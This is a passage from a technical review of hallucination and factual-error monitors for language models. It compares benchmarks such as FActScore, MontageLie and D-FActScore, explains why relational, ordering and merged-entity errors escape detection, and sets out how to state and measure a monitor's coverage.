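*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combined six datasets of human-marked errors, including RAGTruth, FavaBench and HalluEntity, and tested seven detectors on them. Detectors trained on one dataset often did badly on others. LettuceDetect's larger model had an average span F1 of 0.83 on RAGTruth's answers and 0.24 on FavaBench. FAVA also scored 0.24 on FavaBench, although Mishra and colleagues had built the benchmark alongside it.

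GPT-5-mini was the most consistent detector. It received the response and the evidence, reasoned step by step, and then listed the unsupported passages. Its flags overlapped with 7,542 of the 10,066 marked spans, or 75%. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 sort the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed entirely.

| Reason for the miss | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralization | 14% |
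| Unsupported detail | 11% |
| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

Misattribution is the category closest to relational error. It includes attributing one entity's facts to another and merging information from separate cases. It accounts for 7% of the misses, or about 177 spans. Recall can't be calculated from this, because Huang and Lane didn't count the misattributions that GPT-5-mini caught. The model would have missed almost 90% of misattributions if the data contained 200 in total, but about 9% if it contained 2,000.

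Labelling errors have a bigger effect. If GPT-5.4 is right, about 1,600 of the marked spans, or 16%, are not clear errors, and even a perfect detector would be counted as missing them. Leaving them out raises GPT-5-mini's recall from 75% to 89%.

But no expert checked GPT-5.4's judgments, and Huang and Lane treat the shares as approximate. GPT-5.4 may well share weaknesses with GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same company. If both tend to miss reversed relations, GPT-5.4 would attribute GPT-5-mini's misses to the annotator, and the largest category would hide a real blind spot. People would have to recheck a sample of those spans to rule this out.

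### Natural errors compared with planted ones

Results on natural and planted errors agree best for contradictions that reuse the source's content. LettuceDetect was weak on planted contradictions of this kind, and Yamada and Arase's detector was weak on natural ones. The two detectors score tokens quite differently, so the weakness isn't limited to one design. However, both were trained on RAGTruth's labels, in which conflicts are much less common than baseless additions, and this could explain why both are weak.

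The results also agree to some extent that relation errors are harder for language models to classify than entity errors, unless the models were trained on similar examples. The gap on planted errors in *Halluverse-M3* also appears in o3's results, and FAVA shows a gap on natural errors. GPT-4's results are too erratic to confirm the gap.

None of these studies reports recall separately for natural errors in negations, comparisons or the order of events. Such errors may be too rare in the available data. To estimate recall to within 10 percentage points, a researcher needs about 96 examples of an error. If false negations make up at most 1.1% of errors, as in the Arabic answers, annotators would have to mark at least 8,700 errors to find that many, more than three times what the experts marked for HalluTruthQA-4K. Planting errors takes much less work, so planted negations are likely to remain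 the main test of whether a monitor can catch false negations.

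## Checking claim by claim, and falsehoods made by arrangement

If a token-level monitor might miss relations, the usual alternative is to split the output into short statements and check each one as a whole. This helps with swapped roles and missing negations, but a text can still mislead when every statement in it is true.

### How FActScore checks a text

An atomic claim is a short statement with one piece of information, extracted from a longer text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, score a text by the share of its atomic claims that a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, supports:

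FActScore = supported claims / all claims

Three AI systems wrote biographies of 183 people. A language model split each biography into claims, and people corrected the list. Other people then looked up each claim in Wikipedia. The biographies averaged 26 to 41 claims, depending on the system, and checking each biography cost about $4. On average, Wikipedia supported 58% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies and 71% in those by PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

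Suppose Ana hired Ben in March, and a model writes "Ben hired Ana in March". A list of the entities (Ben, Ana, March) contains no errors. The atomic claims are "Ben hired Ana" and "The hiring was in March". The first claim states who hired whom, so the checker can compare it with the source without identifying which word is wrong. Similarly, "Alfred Hitchcock won the Academy Award for Best Director" is one false claim, even though the error is a missing "never".

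The method also catches such errors in practice. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that William Waldegrave's grandfather was James II, but James II was the grandfather of the first Earl Waldegrave. William Waldegrave and James II are both real people, and only the claimed relation between them is false.

Splitting also helps with small errors in long answers. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that its HallDetect system splits answers because a single score for a whole response can hide one false statement among many correct ones.

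To avoid the cost of human checkers, Min, Krishna and colleagues also built an automatic version, which retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. With the best checker for each system, the estimated score was within 2 percentage points of the human one. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, and a monitor has to be right about individual claims. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the smaller model they tried, but most of its errors came from accepting unsupported claims.

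Some versions of the checker also hide each token of the claim in turn and average the probabilities that another model gives to the hidden tokens. This reintroduces a token-level score, and one wrong "not" would probably change the average only a little.

### True claims in a false order

The earlier proof about word order applies to claims as well as tokens. FActScore checks each claim separately and averages the results, so the order of the claims doesn't matter. Two texts that produce the same claims get the same score, however good the checker is.

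Suppose the following events happened in this order:

1. Ana's firm lost its largest client.
2. Its profits fell.
3. Ana hired Ben.
4. Ana sold the firm.

Suppose a model writes, "Ana hired Ben. The firm lost its largest client. Its profits fell. Ana sold the firm." All four claims are true, so the text gets a FActScore of 100%. But readers will probably conclude that Ben had something to do with the firm's trouble, when it actually began before he arrived.

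*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts. It has 1,303 instances, each with a source (a television transcript or a literary text), a correct summary and four misleading versions. To make the misleading versions, GPT-4o-mini listed the events in the summary and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the new text one event at a time, and was told that each event happened after everything already written. Two people checked 200 of the misleading texts. At every level of difficulty, they judged that at least 94% read smoothly, at least 98% kept the events intact and at least 96% changed the meaning.

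The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs in the wrong order. A text with few wrong pairs is harder to catch because it stays close to the truth. With n events there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the four events above make six. The misleading text, in the order 3, 1, 2, 4, puts the hiring before both the loss of the client and the fall in profits. The other four pairs are in the right order, so the share is 2/6, or 0.33, which MontageLie classes as hard.

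With four events, the only other number of wrong pairs that fits one of the benchmark's levels is five, which gives 0.83 and counts as easy. The extreme level requires at least five events. With five, swapping two neighbouring events makes one of the ten pairs wrong, which gives 0.1.

This measure treats all pairs alike, although swapping a cause and its effect misleads readers more than swapping two unrelated events. Some texts at the extreme level may therefore be hard to detect partly because they are barely misleading.

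The table gives AUCs for several methods, with the share of wrongly ordered pairs under each level. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a text shares with the source, and AlignScore checks a text sentence by sentence. The two whole-text judges are language models that read the source and the summary and give one rating. DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Easy (0.80–0.90) | Medium (0.55–0.65) | Hard (0.30–0.40) | Extreme (0.05–0.15) | Average |
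|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| FActScore | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AlignScore | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B, whole text | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole text | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| DoveScore | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

FActScore is at chance, as the argument about averages predicts. AlignScore does slightly better, but it probably isn't detecting the wrong order, because its AUC hardly changes between the easy and extreme levels. ROUGE-1 ignores order and still reaches 0.54, so the rewritten summaries must differ slightly in wording from the correct ones. AlignScore may be responding to similar differences. The whole-text judges do get worse as the reordering gets subtler, which suggests they respond to order to some extent.

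The test probably understates what whole-text judges can do. Zheng and colleagues asked them to rate from 1 to 5 whether the summary contained only statements that the source entails. Their instructions didn't mention order, and the judges had to give only the number, without written reasoning. A five-point scale also produces many ties, which pull an AUC towards 0.5.

All the judges are models from 2024 and 2025. There seem to be no published results on MontageLie for the leading models of 2026, which may well do much better. A stronger model wouldn't help FActScore in the same way, because even a perfect checker would correctly accept every claim in both versions.

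### Checking the order of events

DoveScore adds order to the claim-by-claim method. A language model splits the text into events, such as "Ana hired Ben", and descriptions that don't depend on time, such as "Ana's firm is in Leeds". It checks each one against the source. It then sorts the correct events twice, once by when they happened according to the source and once according to the text. The final score is

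α · S_E · S_O + (1 − α) · S_D

where α is the share of facts that are events, S_E is the share of events that are correct, and S_D is the share of descriptions that are correct. S_O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order.

If the misleading text about Ana also contained the true description of Leeds, α would be 4/5 and S_O would be 0.67, so the score would be 0.8 × 1 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 1, or about 0.73. The same facts in the right order would score 1. A text that starts at the end and goes back isn't penalized if it makes clear when things happened and the model sorts them correctly.

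DoveScore's average AUC is 0.15 higher than FActScore's when both use the same language model. But it is only 0.01 higher than the AUC from asking that model to rate the whole text, and at the extreme level it is slightly worse. If the splitting, checking and sorting were perfect, every correct summary would score 1 and every reordered one would score less, so the AUC would be 1. The low AUC therefore reflects how often GPT-4o-mini made mistakes in these steps. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting most needs further research.

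Facts given in the correct order can still be joined by a false causal claim. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and only the "because" is false. DoveScore would classify both facts as descriptions and, if it split them apart, give the sentence a perfect score.

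Catching this error requires checking the causal link itself. In *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking*, Rebboud, Lisena and Troncy (2025) write that automated fact-checkers lacked dedicated causal reasoning. Their method extracts the relations between events from the claim and the evidence, then uses rules to look for conflicts between the two chains of events.

### Two people with one name

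True claims can also add up to a false text when they are about different people, which is a binding error spread over several sentences. Chiang and Lee had Llama-2-13B-chat write a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The biography gives the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the football figure's death year, 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, but no such person existed.

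To measure the problem, they collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia, and gave the models retrieved passages that could cover different people with the same name. Their modified score, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best matches the group, and checks all the group's claims against that page alone.

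People applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98% | 92% |
| Tulu-v2-13B | 92% | 83% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 95% | 78% |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first score and lower on the second. Chiang and Lee found that Llama often copied whole sentences from the passages, which kept each claim accurate, while Tulu was better at keeping facts about different people separate. These figures show that a model can improve its FActScore by copying without becoming more accurate about who did what. They don't show how often models merge people in ordinary use, because Chiang and Lee chose easily confused names. All three models are also now old.

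The automatic version of D-FActScore gave Llama 86%, while human raters gave it 78%. The automatic version counted the different people described in each biography almost as well as the raters did, so much of the remaining error probably came from later steps, such as choosing the right page or checking the claims.

### How large should a claim be?

The claim "Dick Hanley died in 1970" has too little context to check because it doesn't identify which Dick Hanley died. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) propose that a claim should keep its original meaning when it stands alone, and should add only as much context as that requires. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer, won a medal" meets both requirements if there are other people called Ann Jansson. Adding her birth date and club would make the claim harder to confirm, since few documents about her medal mention them.

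They tested this on 726 claims from Chiang and Lee's biographies. A verdict counted as correct only if it also rested on the right person's page. Accuracy was 69% with atomic claims and 75% after a language model had added identifying details. On claims that people had marked as unsupported, accuracy rose from 22% to 39%, so the checker still accepted about three in five of them.

Adding context to a claim can also make it harder to tell what is wrong. Suppose "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The *Blackpink in Your Area* compilation album was released in 2018". If the evidence confirms the year but doesn't mention a compilation, the checker rejects the whole claim. Gunjal and Durrett tested two ways of adding context on 812 claims, using evidence written to leave out one such detail. Unnecessary additions caused false rejections of this kind for 1.7% of the claims with the more cautious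 method and 9.6% with the other. At the higher rate, a biography with 35 claims would have about three such rejections.

*TriQua* tries to keep the context without letting one wrong detail condemn everything else. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, represent a simple claim as a subject, a relation and an object. They attach context as separate qualifiers, much like the attributes in the notation used to define relational errors. "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments" becomes

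(France, has population of, 64.5 million), time: 2026, excluding: overseas departments

The checker reads all of this together but can mark one part as wrong. If only the year is wrong, the claim gets two points out of three.

Liu and colleagues tell the extracting model to keep a negation inside the relation, and never to extract a positive relation with the "not" in a qualifier. The claim that Hitchcock never won the Best Director Oscar would become (Alfred Hitchcock, never won, Academy Award for Best Director). Qualifiers can express time, cause and sequence, and a "compared to" qualifier names the other item in a comparison such as "includes more code examples".

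Such context is common. About 44% of the claims extracted from ChatGPT biographies had at least one qualifier, as did 39% of those from longer GPT-4 answers on a range of topics. A rival method uses plain triples. A language model judged that 99% of its claims from the biographies preserved the meaning of the text, but on the longer answers this fell to 93%, compared with 99% for *TriQua*. A second judge put the last two figures at 91% and 98%. Both judges found the same pattern, but no people checked their judgments.

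It may be better not to split a short claim when the evidence is already at hand. In another test by Liu and colleagues, checking whole claims gave F1 scores of 86.2% and 87.6% with two models, while *TriQua* scored 85.9% and 83.5%. *TriQua* rejected too many true claims because it rejected a whole claim if any one part was refuted. The test did not include retrieval, where smaller claims might help find the right evidence.

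A different approach keeps the claims small and uses the evidence better. *FactReasoner* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) computes a probability for each claim from how the retrieved passages relate to the claims and to each other. In one example, one passage supports a claim and another contradicts it, which gives the claim a probability of 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises the probability to 0.59.

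*FactReasoner* had an F1 of 0.83 on ChatGPT biographies, compared with 0.73 for FActScore, with Llama 3.1 70B as the underlying model. Nearly all the improvement over its simplest version came from comparing each claim with every retrieved passage, including passages found for other claims. Modelling the relations between passages added no measurable improvement.

For n claims and m passages, the full version of *FactReasoner* also needs on the order of n·m + m² calls to a language model, while FActScore needs about n. With 35 claims and 60 passages, that is roughly 5,700 calls compared with 35. *FactReasoner* still has no term for how one claim relates to another, so its verdicts on the four events about Ana would be the same in any order.

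### What splitting can lose

Claim extraction can remove an error before the claims are checked. "The Berlin Wall fell after the Soviet Union dissolved" is false, but a model could split it into "The Berlin Wall fell" and "The Soviet Union dissolved", which are both true. Neither claim includes "after", the word that states the false relation.

Some definitions of an atomic claim encourage this. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a pipeline that checks each claim's grammar and counts it as atomic only if it has no adverbial clause. Clauses that begin with "after", "before" or "because" are usually adverbial, so applying this rule strictly would break up claims that state an order or a cause. The pipeline does repair another kind of loss. When it splits a sentence about Albert Einstein and the second half begins with "He", it replaces "He" with his name.

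Other developers try to protect relations explicitly. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) requires the model to list any causes, time sequences, comparisons and negations in a sentence before splitting it. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a separate step to restore missing relations of time, cause and comparison. Both steps depend on the extracting model following its instructions, and the second paper uses the fairly small Llama 3 8B.

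A model can also correct an error while extracting a claim. If the output is "Alexander the Great taught Aristotle", the model may write down "Aristotle taught Alexander the Great", and the checker will approve the corrected claim. HallDetect guards against this by requiring the model to copy claims word for word. That conflicts with the need to replace pronouns and add context, so a developer has to decide which kind of mistake is worse.

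None of these safeguards helps when the text only implies the relation. The misleading story about Ana has no "after" or "because" to preserve. Liu and colleagues instruct *TriQua*'s extractor to ignore anything the text doesn't state outright. This prevents invented claims, but it also means *TriQua* should miss most of the errors in MontageLie.

Claim checking is also slower than a streaming probe. The extractor usually has to wait for the end of a sentence, and then the system must retrieve evidence and check each claim. By then, the user may already have read the false statement. Checking the order of events takes even longer, because the text can correct a false impression several sentences later, for example by adding that the client had left before Ben arrived.

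## What a claim of monitor coverage must state

To choose between a streaming probe and a claim checker, or to decide whether to run both, a developer needs to know what share of all errors each one catches. When there are several types of error, this coverage is a weighted sum:

C = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₖrₖ

Each s is one error type's share of all errors, and each r is the monitor's recall on that type. All the recalls must be measured at the same threshold, and therefore at the same false-positive rate.

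Suppose a model's answers contain 600 entity errors and 400 relational errors. If the monitor catches 70% of the entity errors and 20% of the relational errors, its overall coverage is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%.

Suppose annotators mark every entity error but only 50 of the relational ones, and the monitor catches 20% of those 50. The test then records 420 + 10 = 430 catches out of 650 errors, so the developer reports a recall of 66%. The monitor still misses 500 errors, but the test includes only 220 of them. The test also counts the monitor's 70 correct flags on unlabelled relational errors as false alarms.

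### Errors that nobody labelled

Recall is the share of labelled errors that a monitor catches, so an error that no annotator marked can't count as missed. Obeso and colleagues score the entity probes described earlier only on labelled entity spans, so their best recall on long answers, 72%, leaves out any errors outside those spans.

The labelling procedure found 81% of planted errors. If it also finds 81% of natural errors, the probe's coverage is between 58% and 77%. The lower figure assumes that the probe catches none of the unlabelled errors (0.81 × 0.72), and the higher figure assumes that it catches all of them. Coverage is probably nearer the lower figure, because the probe learned from the same kind of labels. The range is rough, since the procedure also marks some correct entities as errors.

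RAGTruth, which has human labels, seems to have a much larger gap. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a relabelled subset of 408 outputs in which the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. LettuceDetect found only 13.5% of the marked text in this subset, though 91% of the text it flagged was indeed wrong. With the original labels, Yamada and Arase had measured its recall at 62% on answers and 36% on summaries. The samples differ, so the recall figures aren't strictly comparable, but LettuceDetect missed far more than the original labels could show.

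Yu and colleagues then relabelled RAGTruth's whole test set and categorized the 3,540 spans they had added. About 25% were numerical or logical inconsistencies. In one case, according to the source, an illness affected 100 people (95 passengers and 5 crew), but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Both numbers and both groups are in the source, but the model used the total as the number of passengers.

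The new labels may also be biased. Yu and colleagues used a language model to choose which outputs to recheck, and their claim checker, which also uses a language model, did best on the new labels. Another 39% of the added spans were unsupported generalizations, some of which the first annotators may have thought acceptable.

Even experts miss many errors on a first reading. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, had professional translators review their own error marks on machine translations. The translators deleted about a tenth of their marks and added 30% to 41% more. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they added 55% to 59% more.

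Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, found a larger gap in chatbot answers to medical questions. Medical experts or fact-checkers settled the disputed cases to produce the final labels. A typical first annotator had marked only about 20% of the sections those labels counted as wrong, while GPT-5 found 71% to 80% of them. GPT-5's precision was 90% against the final labels but only 2% against the labels on which all the first annotators agreed, because those earlier labels were incomplete.

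Labels can also mark correct text as an error. *LEMON* (2026) reports an audit of hallucination spans marked by a language model. Wrongly marked text was the main problem, and clear misses were rare. A developer therefore has to measure both missed errors and wrongly marked text in the labels.

Two people can mark the same outputs independently to estimate how many labels are missing. Suppose the first marks 60 errors and the second marks 50, including 30 of the first person's 60. If the second person also found half of all errors, there are about 100, and the two together missed about 20. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to notice, which seems likely for relational errors. Planting known errors of each type before labelling gives a second check.

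### What counts as a catch

Even with complete labels, someone has to decide whether a flag on "Ana" catches the error in "Ben hired Ana". Belikova and Rykov treat a score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together. In simplified form, they write the score of detector d on benchmark B as

S(d; B) = average of μ(converted output, label)

where μ is the benchmark's metric and the average runs over its examples. "Converted" means that the detector's output has been put into the benchmark's units, for example by joining tokens into spans. A different metric, unit or set of examples can change the score even though the detector stays the same. That is how one prediction in their example can score anywhere from 0.27 to 1.00.

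Annotators sometimes disagree about boundaries. Several people marked each of 154 English outputs, which gave 6,280 pairs of annotations where both people had marked something but their marks differed. In 22% of these pairs, one person's spans lay inside the other's.

Belikova and Rykov then treated one annotator's spans as a prediction and the combined spans of the others as the correct answer. For predictions that lay inside the correct spans, the average F1 was 0.03 when boundaries had to match exactly and 0.61 when shared characters were counted. Their own metric, Span Coverage F1, gave 1.00 because it accepts any prediction that lies within a marked span. Their tests also showed the metric's obvious weakness, which is that marking a single character in each span still scores 1.00 while covering only 3% of the marked text.

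The right choice depends on how the flags are used. One flagged word is enough if a person will reread the sentence, but the monitor has to find every wrong word if software deletes whatever is flagged. Counting shared characters also tends to lower recall, especially on relational errors, because annotators often mark the whole clause as the error.

A claim must also state the unit of its false-positive rate, such as entities or whole answers. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 10% of correct entities, and each answer contains 30 entities. If the flags are independent, 96% of fully correct answers will have at least one false flag. "A 10% false-positive rate" could also describe a monitor that flags only 10% of fully correct answers.

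### Finding weak types of error

Medical researchers call the same problem hidden stratification, which means that a test set contains unlabelled groups on which a system does much worse. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* describes a system that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays with an AUC of 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but 0.77 for those without, who were untreated and therefore in danger.

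The researchers used three methods to find such groups, and each has a limitation that matters for monitors. The first is to list the groups in advance and label them, which misses any group nobody thought of. The second is to read the system's errors and look for patterns, as the radiologist did. This works only if the errors are labelled, so it has the same denominator problem.

The third method uses software to cluster cases by the system's internal features. On the lung X-rays, drains were present in 17% of cases in a cluster with many errors and 84% in a cluster with few, so clustering would have pointed to the problem. On another dataset, clustering didn't separate the groups well. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training tends to make networks discard differences that don't help with their task. If a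 monitor's features barely distinguish "Ana hired Ben" from "Ben hired Ana", clustering them won't reveal that the monitor misses swapped roles.

For monitors of factual error, listing the error types in advance is therefore the best place to start. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* calls for evaluating each relevant subset separately, and notes that the results are important for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration.

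A low score on one type of error can still have another cause, such as shorter errors or harder topics. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for breast density, race and age when evaluating a mammography system. The system still missed more cases of architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern. A test of monitors should likewise compare entity and relational errors of similar length on similar topics.

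Language researchers have developed two methods for testing specific abilities. One is the contrast set, which groups an existing test question with slightly edited versions of it. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make the edits, which usually changed the correct answer. On DROP, a reading test that requires counting and sorting, a leading model's F1 fell from 80% on the original questions to 54% on the edited ones. The model got every version right in only 39% of the sets. It did worse when the edit changed the order of events (47%) than when it added a reasoning step (68%).

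Editing usually took one to three minutes per question, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 questions. Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but can't prove that the model has it, because nobody can test every possible edit.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a grid for planning tests. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, event order, or who did what to whom. The columns are three kinds of test: simple cases with known answers, edits that should leave the output unchanged, and edits that should change it in a known direction.

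The grid helps because a model can pass one test of negation for the wrong reason. Ribeiro and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model that judged whether two questions meant the same thing, with 91% accuracy on the usual test set. It never failed on pairs such as becoming "a biased person" and "a person who is not biased", which differ in meaning. But it failed on 89% of pairs such as "a positive person" and "a person who is not negative", which should count as the same. It seems to have treated "not" as a sign of difference. Similarly, a monitor that flagged every "not" would pass a test made up only of false negations.

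The models in both studies are long out of date, but the methods work just as well on current monitors.

### A test for five kinds of error

A developer can combine these methods by writing, for each fact, a false sentence and a correct one that contains the same suspicious wording.

| Kind | Fact | False | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | Ana hired Ben. | Ben hired Ana. | Ben was hired by Ana. |
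| Comparison | The Nile is longer than the Danube. | The Nile is shorter than the Danube. | The Danube is shorter than the Nile. |
| Count | Two of the firm's five offices are in Germany. | Three of its offices are in Germany. | Three of its offices are outside Germany. |
| Negation | Hitchcock was nominated but never won. | Hitchcock was not nominated. | Hitchcock did not win. |
| Order | The client left before Ana hired Ben. | The client left after Ana hired Ben. | Ana hired Ben after the client left. |

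Each fact should also have a version with an invented item, such as "Ana hired Dov". The developer can then compare recall on entity and relational errors in sentences of the same length about the same topic. The sentences should appear inside full answers, since those are what the monitor will have to check.

The developer then sets one threshold, using ordinary correct answers from the monitored model, and keeps it for every type of error. Separate thresholds for each type would overstate the recall achievable in use, because nobody knows in advance which type of error a sentence contains.

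To find out how common each type of error is, people have to label natural outputs, reading the whole text and not just its names and numbers. They should assign the types before seeing the monitor's scores, and more than one person should label each output. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually and 89% of the time when two agreed.

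The natural errors also show whether the planted ones were realistic. If a monitor catches 80% of planted swaps and 30% of natural ones, the coverage formula should use the 30% figure.

All of these figures need confidence intervals. The table shows how precise an observed recall of 20% is, using the Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion.

| Errors tested | Errors caught | 95% interval for recall |
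|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 9% to 39% |
| 100 | 20 | 13% to 29% |
| 400 | 80 | 16% to 24% |

At a 10% false-positive rate, 25 errors are too few to distinguish a monitor that catches 20% of them from one with a blind spot. A sample of 100 errors is enough, but only barely. Cecil and Freedman give a real example of this small-sample problem. GPT-5 found five of the six errors on which all the first annotators agreed, a recall of 83% with an interval from 43% to 100%.

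These intervals assume that the errors are independent. If 100 errors come from only 20 answers, the true uncertainty is larger, because errors in one answer often share a topic and a cause. Sampling more answers reduces this uncertainty more than labelling more errors in the same answers.

### How developers word their claims

Published claims about monitors rarely give all this information. Obeso and colleagues are fairly careful. Their title and abstract limit the claim to entities such as names, dates and citations, and they say more work is needed before deployment. But they justify this focus by writing that "incorrect claims typically contain fabricated or misused entities". "Misused" covers every real person placed in a wrong role, and they report no separate recall for such errors.

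Kovács and Recski trained LettuceDetect only to separate hallucinated from supported text, without using RAGTruth's four error types. That is a reasonable way to train a tagger, but a test that doesn't separate results by type can't show whether the tagger is weak on one of them.

The claims for HaluGate are much stronger. vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, introduced this monitor in December 2025 to check answers against data that a model has retrieved with tools. At the end of the announcement, vLLM promises that when a model has accurate data and still answers wrongly, "HaluGate will catch it before your users do". Earlier, the announcement says that the token-level detector alone misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong. The limitations section covers only answers with no data to check against and doesn't mention any type of error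 that HaluGate might miss when the data are available.

Yu and colleagues describe their claim checker as a way to prioritize suspicious outputs for review, and say it doesn't replace exhaustive human review when the stakes are high. This claim is easier to defend, because a tool for prioritizing can be useful even if it misses many errors.

A safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, needs a more exact claim if it relies on a monitor. Using the invented monitor from the start of this section, the claim might read as follows:

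> Two annotators independently labelled 1,000 errors in 2,000 of this model's answers to customers' questions. At a threshold that flags 5% of correct sentences, the monitor flagged 70% of the 600 entity errors (66% to 74%) and 20% of the 400 relational errors (16% to 24%). Overall, it flagged 50% of the errors. A flag on any word in the false sentence counted as a catch. The annotators found 90% of planted entity errors and 60% of planted relational errors.

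The reader learns from the last sentence that the true share of relational errors is probably higher than 40%, so coverage is probably below 50%. Another developer can use the separate recalls to calculate coverage for a different mix of errors.

### Does a second monitor add coverage?

Coverage depends first on how the monitors are connected. HaluGate runs several models in sequence. A classifier decides whether a question needs fact-checking, and then a token-level tagger modelled on LettuceDetect marks unsupported words in the answer. A third model compares each marked span with the retrieved data and drops the flag if the data support the span.

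The third model receives only what the tagger has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover a missed error. Suppose the first classifier passes 96% of the errors to the tagger, the tagger catches 53% of those, and the third model keeps 95% of the correct flags. Coverage is then 0.96 × 0.53 × 0.95, or about 48%, which is lower than the tagger's recall alone.

The last step could be especially harmful for relational errors. In vLLM's example, the tagger marks "built in 1950" and the third model classifies it as contradicting the data. But if the tagger marks only "Ben" in "Ben hired Ana", the third model gets a name that appears in the data, so it may classify the span as supported and drop a correct flag. Passing the whole sentence to the third model would avoid this, but it wouldn't help with sentences the tagger never flagged.

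Running monitors side by side can add coverage, because the system can raise a flag when either one does. Suppose a claim checker catches 60% of both entity and relational errors, which gives it 60% coverage alone, and runs alongside the monitor that catches 70% of entity errors and 20% of relational errors. If their misses are independent within each type, together they catch 88% of entity errors and 68% of relational errors, and coverage rises to 80%. If their misses overlap as much as possible, they catch 70% and 60%, and coverage is only 66%.

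The pair also raises more false alarms than either monitor alone. Two monitors that each flag 5% of correct sentences can together flag up to 10%, so a fair comparison uses a single monitor set to flag 10% of them.

Monitors that check different units, such as tokens and claims, can still miss the same errors. On the relabelled subset of RAGTruth, LettuceDetect flagged 23% of the answers that contained an error, and Yu and colleagues' claim checker flagged 72%. Yu and colleagues don't report how many of these answers both monitors flagged, so together the two could catch anywhere from 72% to 95%.

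The claim checker and LettuceDetect may miss some of the same contradictions. On the fully relabelled test set, the claim checker flagged 92% of answers with any error but correctly identified only 41% of those with a contradiction. It probably flagged some of the other 59% as unsupported rather than contradicted, so its true recall on contradictions may be much higher. LettuceDetect was weak on planted contradictions such as flipped negations. If both monitors miss the same contradictions, running them together adds little on the errors where help is most needed.

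Human and automatic checks can also miss the same errors. Cecil and Freedman's data include 35 sections where their prompt design suggested there should be an error, but neither the annotators nor GPT-5 marked one. Some of those sections may have been correct. The errors in the rest would be missing from any test set built by combining the two sets of labels.

A developer can measure the overlap directly by running both monitors on the same labelled errors and counting, for each type, how many errors both, only one, or neither caught. The last count shows how many errors of each type would still go undetected with both monitors in use.
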